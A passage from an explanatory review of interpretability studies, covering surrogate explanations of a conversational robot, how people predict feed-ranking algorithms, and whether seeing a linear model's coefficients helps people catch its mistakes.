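Nobody can read an explanation directly from these networks, so Nigro and colleagues fitted decision trees as surrogates, one for the flat model and one for each stage of the staged model. The language model GPT-5.4 then turned the relevant paths through the trees into text. Like any surrogate, the trees may misrepresent the networks, and the researchers do not report how often the trees' outputs matched the networks'.

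GPT-5.4 had to use the same two headings for both models, one about whom the robot addressed and one about what it said. It also had to keep to the same length and mention no more than the two most relevant features. In the published examples, the staged model's paths contain 19 yes-or-no questions and the flat model's path contains 7, but both explanations are two short paragraphs long. GPT-5.4 also added purposes, writing that addressing both people kept attention shared between them, although the tree had only checked facts such as how much others had spoken to one of them. Participants therefore saw only summaries based on imitations of the levels.

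Twenty people took part online. They rated explanations of video clips, guessed what the robot would do in other clips, and chose between the two explanations shown side by side.

| Measure | Staged | Flat | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen, out of 80 | 45 | 23 | Yes (*p* = 0.014) |
| Average on a standard satisfaction scale | 3.59 | 3.34 | No |
| Average on six questions about clarity, understanding and coherence (1 to 5) | 4.28 | 4.18 | No |
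| Accuracy in predicting the robot | – | – | No |

In the other 12 side-by-side judgements, people accepted both explanations seven times and neither five times. People did not predict the robot significantly better with either explanation than without one.

Nigro and colleagues found that people preferred the staged explanations when they compared the two directly, but the ratings do not support the abstract's other claim, that the staged explanations were "rated as more helpful for understanding robot behaviour". Three of the six questions asked whether the explanations had helped people understand the robot. The researchers planned to test every question separately, but they do not report a significant difference for any of these three.

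The prediction result is weak evidence too. Each person made only two predictions with each kind of explanation, giving 40 predictions for each kind, so a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The task was also hard, because several replies may be reasonable at the same point in a conversation.

In a separate test, 12 people talked to the robot in pairs, without explanations. They gave the staged model higher average ratings on all six questions about its behaviour, but again none of the differences were significant.

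It is not clear why explanations helped people predict the search-and-rescue agents but not this robot. One plausible reason is that each search-and-rescue agent had a strategy that could be stated in one sentence, such as "explore every room before clearing rubble", while the robot's choices depended on many details of who had spoken, to whom and for how long.

### Predicting a model that nobody can read

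Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, developed a theory of when this kind of prediction works. They argue that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

- Available: the idea behind it comes readily to mind. Users of social media soon think of likes, but rarely of commas.
- Compact: people can treat its behaviour as one idea. "Engagement" can be one idea even if it combines likes, replies and views.
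- Aligned: the algorithm applies the idea in the same way as the person. If they disagree about which posts are funny, the person will make wrong predictions.

To test this, they recruited 1,250 people and assigned each of them one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from X. People saw a ranked feed but were not told the rule. They practised with feedback and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

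People were right 85 per cent of the time on average for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54 per cent for the other 20. The least predictable algorithm in the first group reached 79.6 per cent, and the most predictable in the second reached 61.6 per cent.

The table gives an estimated percentage for each combination of conditions, calculated from the coefficients in Popowski and colleagues' statistical model. These estimates describe a typical participant, so they differ slightly from the plain averages.

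| Available | Compact | Aligned | Example of a ranking rule | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Severe toxicity, scored by a neural network | 89% |
| Yes | Yes | No | Likes, with random noise | 58% |
| Yes | No | Yes | Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | 53% |
| No | Yes | Yes | Commas as a share of all punctuation | 58% |
| Yes | No | No | The formula with likes and retweets, with noise | 49% |
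| No | Yes | No | Number of first-person pronouns, with noise | 53% |
| No | No | Yes | A sum of pronoun ratio, word length and punctuation | 58% |
| No | No | No | The same sum, with noise | 48% |

Meeting two of the conditions was hardly better than meeting one. Three of the five predictable algorithms used large neural networks to score posts for toxicity, factual presentation or writing quality. Nobody could follow how such a network reaches its score, but people have their own idea of a toxic post and can predict the ranking from it, as long as the network's scores mostly match their judgement. When posts were ranked by their number of commas, people could hardly predict the ranking from examples, even though the code is a few lines that anyone could read.

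Participants in the experiment never saw the rules, so it doesn't show that readable rules are useless for prediction. Anyone who knew that commas determined the ranking could count them. People who worked out their algorithm's rule completely were right 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those whose idea was completely wrong. The participants' main difficulty was finding the rule, which a readable level would have given them.

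Part of the theory is also almost true by definition. If an algorithm applies an idea just as a person does, a person who has the right idea will predict the algorithm well. The more informative finding is that the idea must also be familiar and simple enough for people to discover.

### Right until something unusual happens

People can score well on such a test and still fail to predict the network's rare failures. They predicted the toxicity ranking by judging toxicity for themselves. This method fails when the network makes a strange mistake that doesn't match their own judgement, which is when a warning would matter most. Similarly, a passenger who predicts an automated car by imagining a careful driver will be wrong when the car does something no careful driver would do.

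Rare failures are also unlikely to turn up in a short set of questions. The feed experiment mostly compared posts that the algorithm ranked very high with posts that it ranked very low, so it included few close comparisons.

Some people predicted well for the wrong reason. One participant put shorter posts first and was right 87 per cent of the time, although her algorithm used likes, retweets and views. Two others did almost perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old, but the algorithm was counting first-person pronouns. These shortcuts worked only because of coincidences in this set of posts.

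More sensible theories can fail in the same way. Ranking by writing quality and ranking by lack of toxicity put 85 per cent of pairs in the same order. A user whose feed is ranked by writing quality could therefore believe for a long time that it hides rude posts, and be surprised when a rude but well-written post appears at the top. Popowski and colleagues accept that people often need to understand an algorithm's internals to detect its errors. Their experiment covered only one kind of task, with algorithms that didn't change over time or adapt to each user.

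### Do people catch a readable model's mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people are better at noticing a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment.

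People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its advice more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 and made the prediction far too high. The table shows whether people who saw the coefficients were worse at correcting this mistake.

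| Experiment | People | What was different | Worse with visible coefficients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about the unusual layout | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

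Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the strange layout because the coefficients gave them too much to look at. The fourth experiment supports this, because a simple warning removed the disadvantage. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients also did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices. A level can therefore be readable in principle but contain too much for someone busy with another task.

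Reading the same model distracted people who were trying to price an apartment, but it helped the researchers find a fault in advance. They could see from the coefficients that the model would overvalue the apartment with three bathrooms, which is why they chose it. This weakness would have been harder to find in an opaque model.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who predicted demand for rental bikes with a transparent model made smaller errors on average than those with an opaque one, but this was only a descriptive trend.

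In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) also used bike rentals, but gave people a deliberately faulty model. They trained an explainable boosting machine on so little data that some of its curves were implausible, such as one that predicted more rentals in strong wind. The 42 participants saw the curves, practised on 16 cases with feedback, and then made new predictions without help.

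Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model, so they had learned to correct it to some extent. But they correctly answered only 48 per cent of questions about how the model worked, where guessing would give 20 per cent. On questions about where it made large errors, they scored 33 per cent, against 17 per cent for guessing. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a fixed page of questions and answers.

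Everyone in this study saw the curves, so the improvement may have come from the feedback or from common sense about cycling. Half of the practice cases were ones the model predicted badly, which made its faults much easier to notice than if they had been rare. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study with an opaque model and a more realistic error rate.
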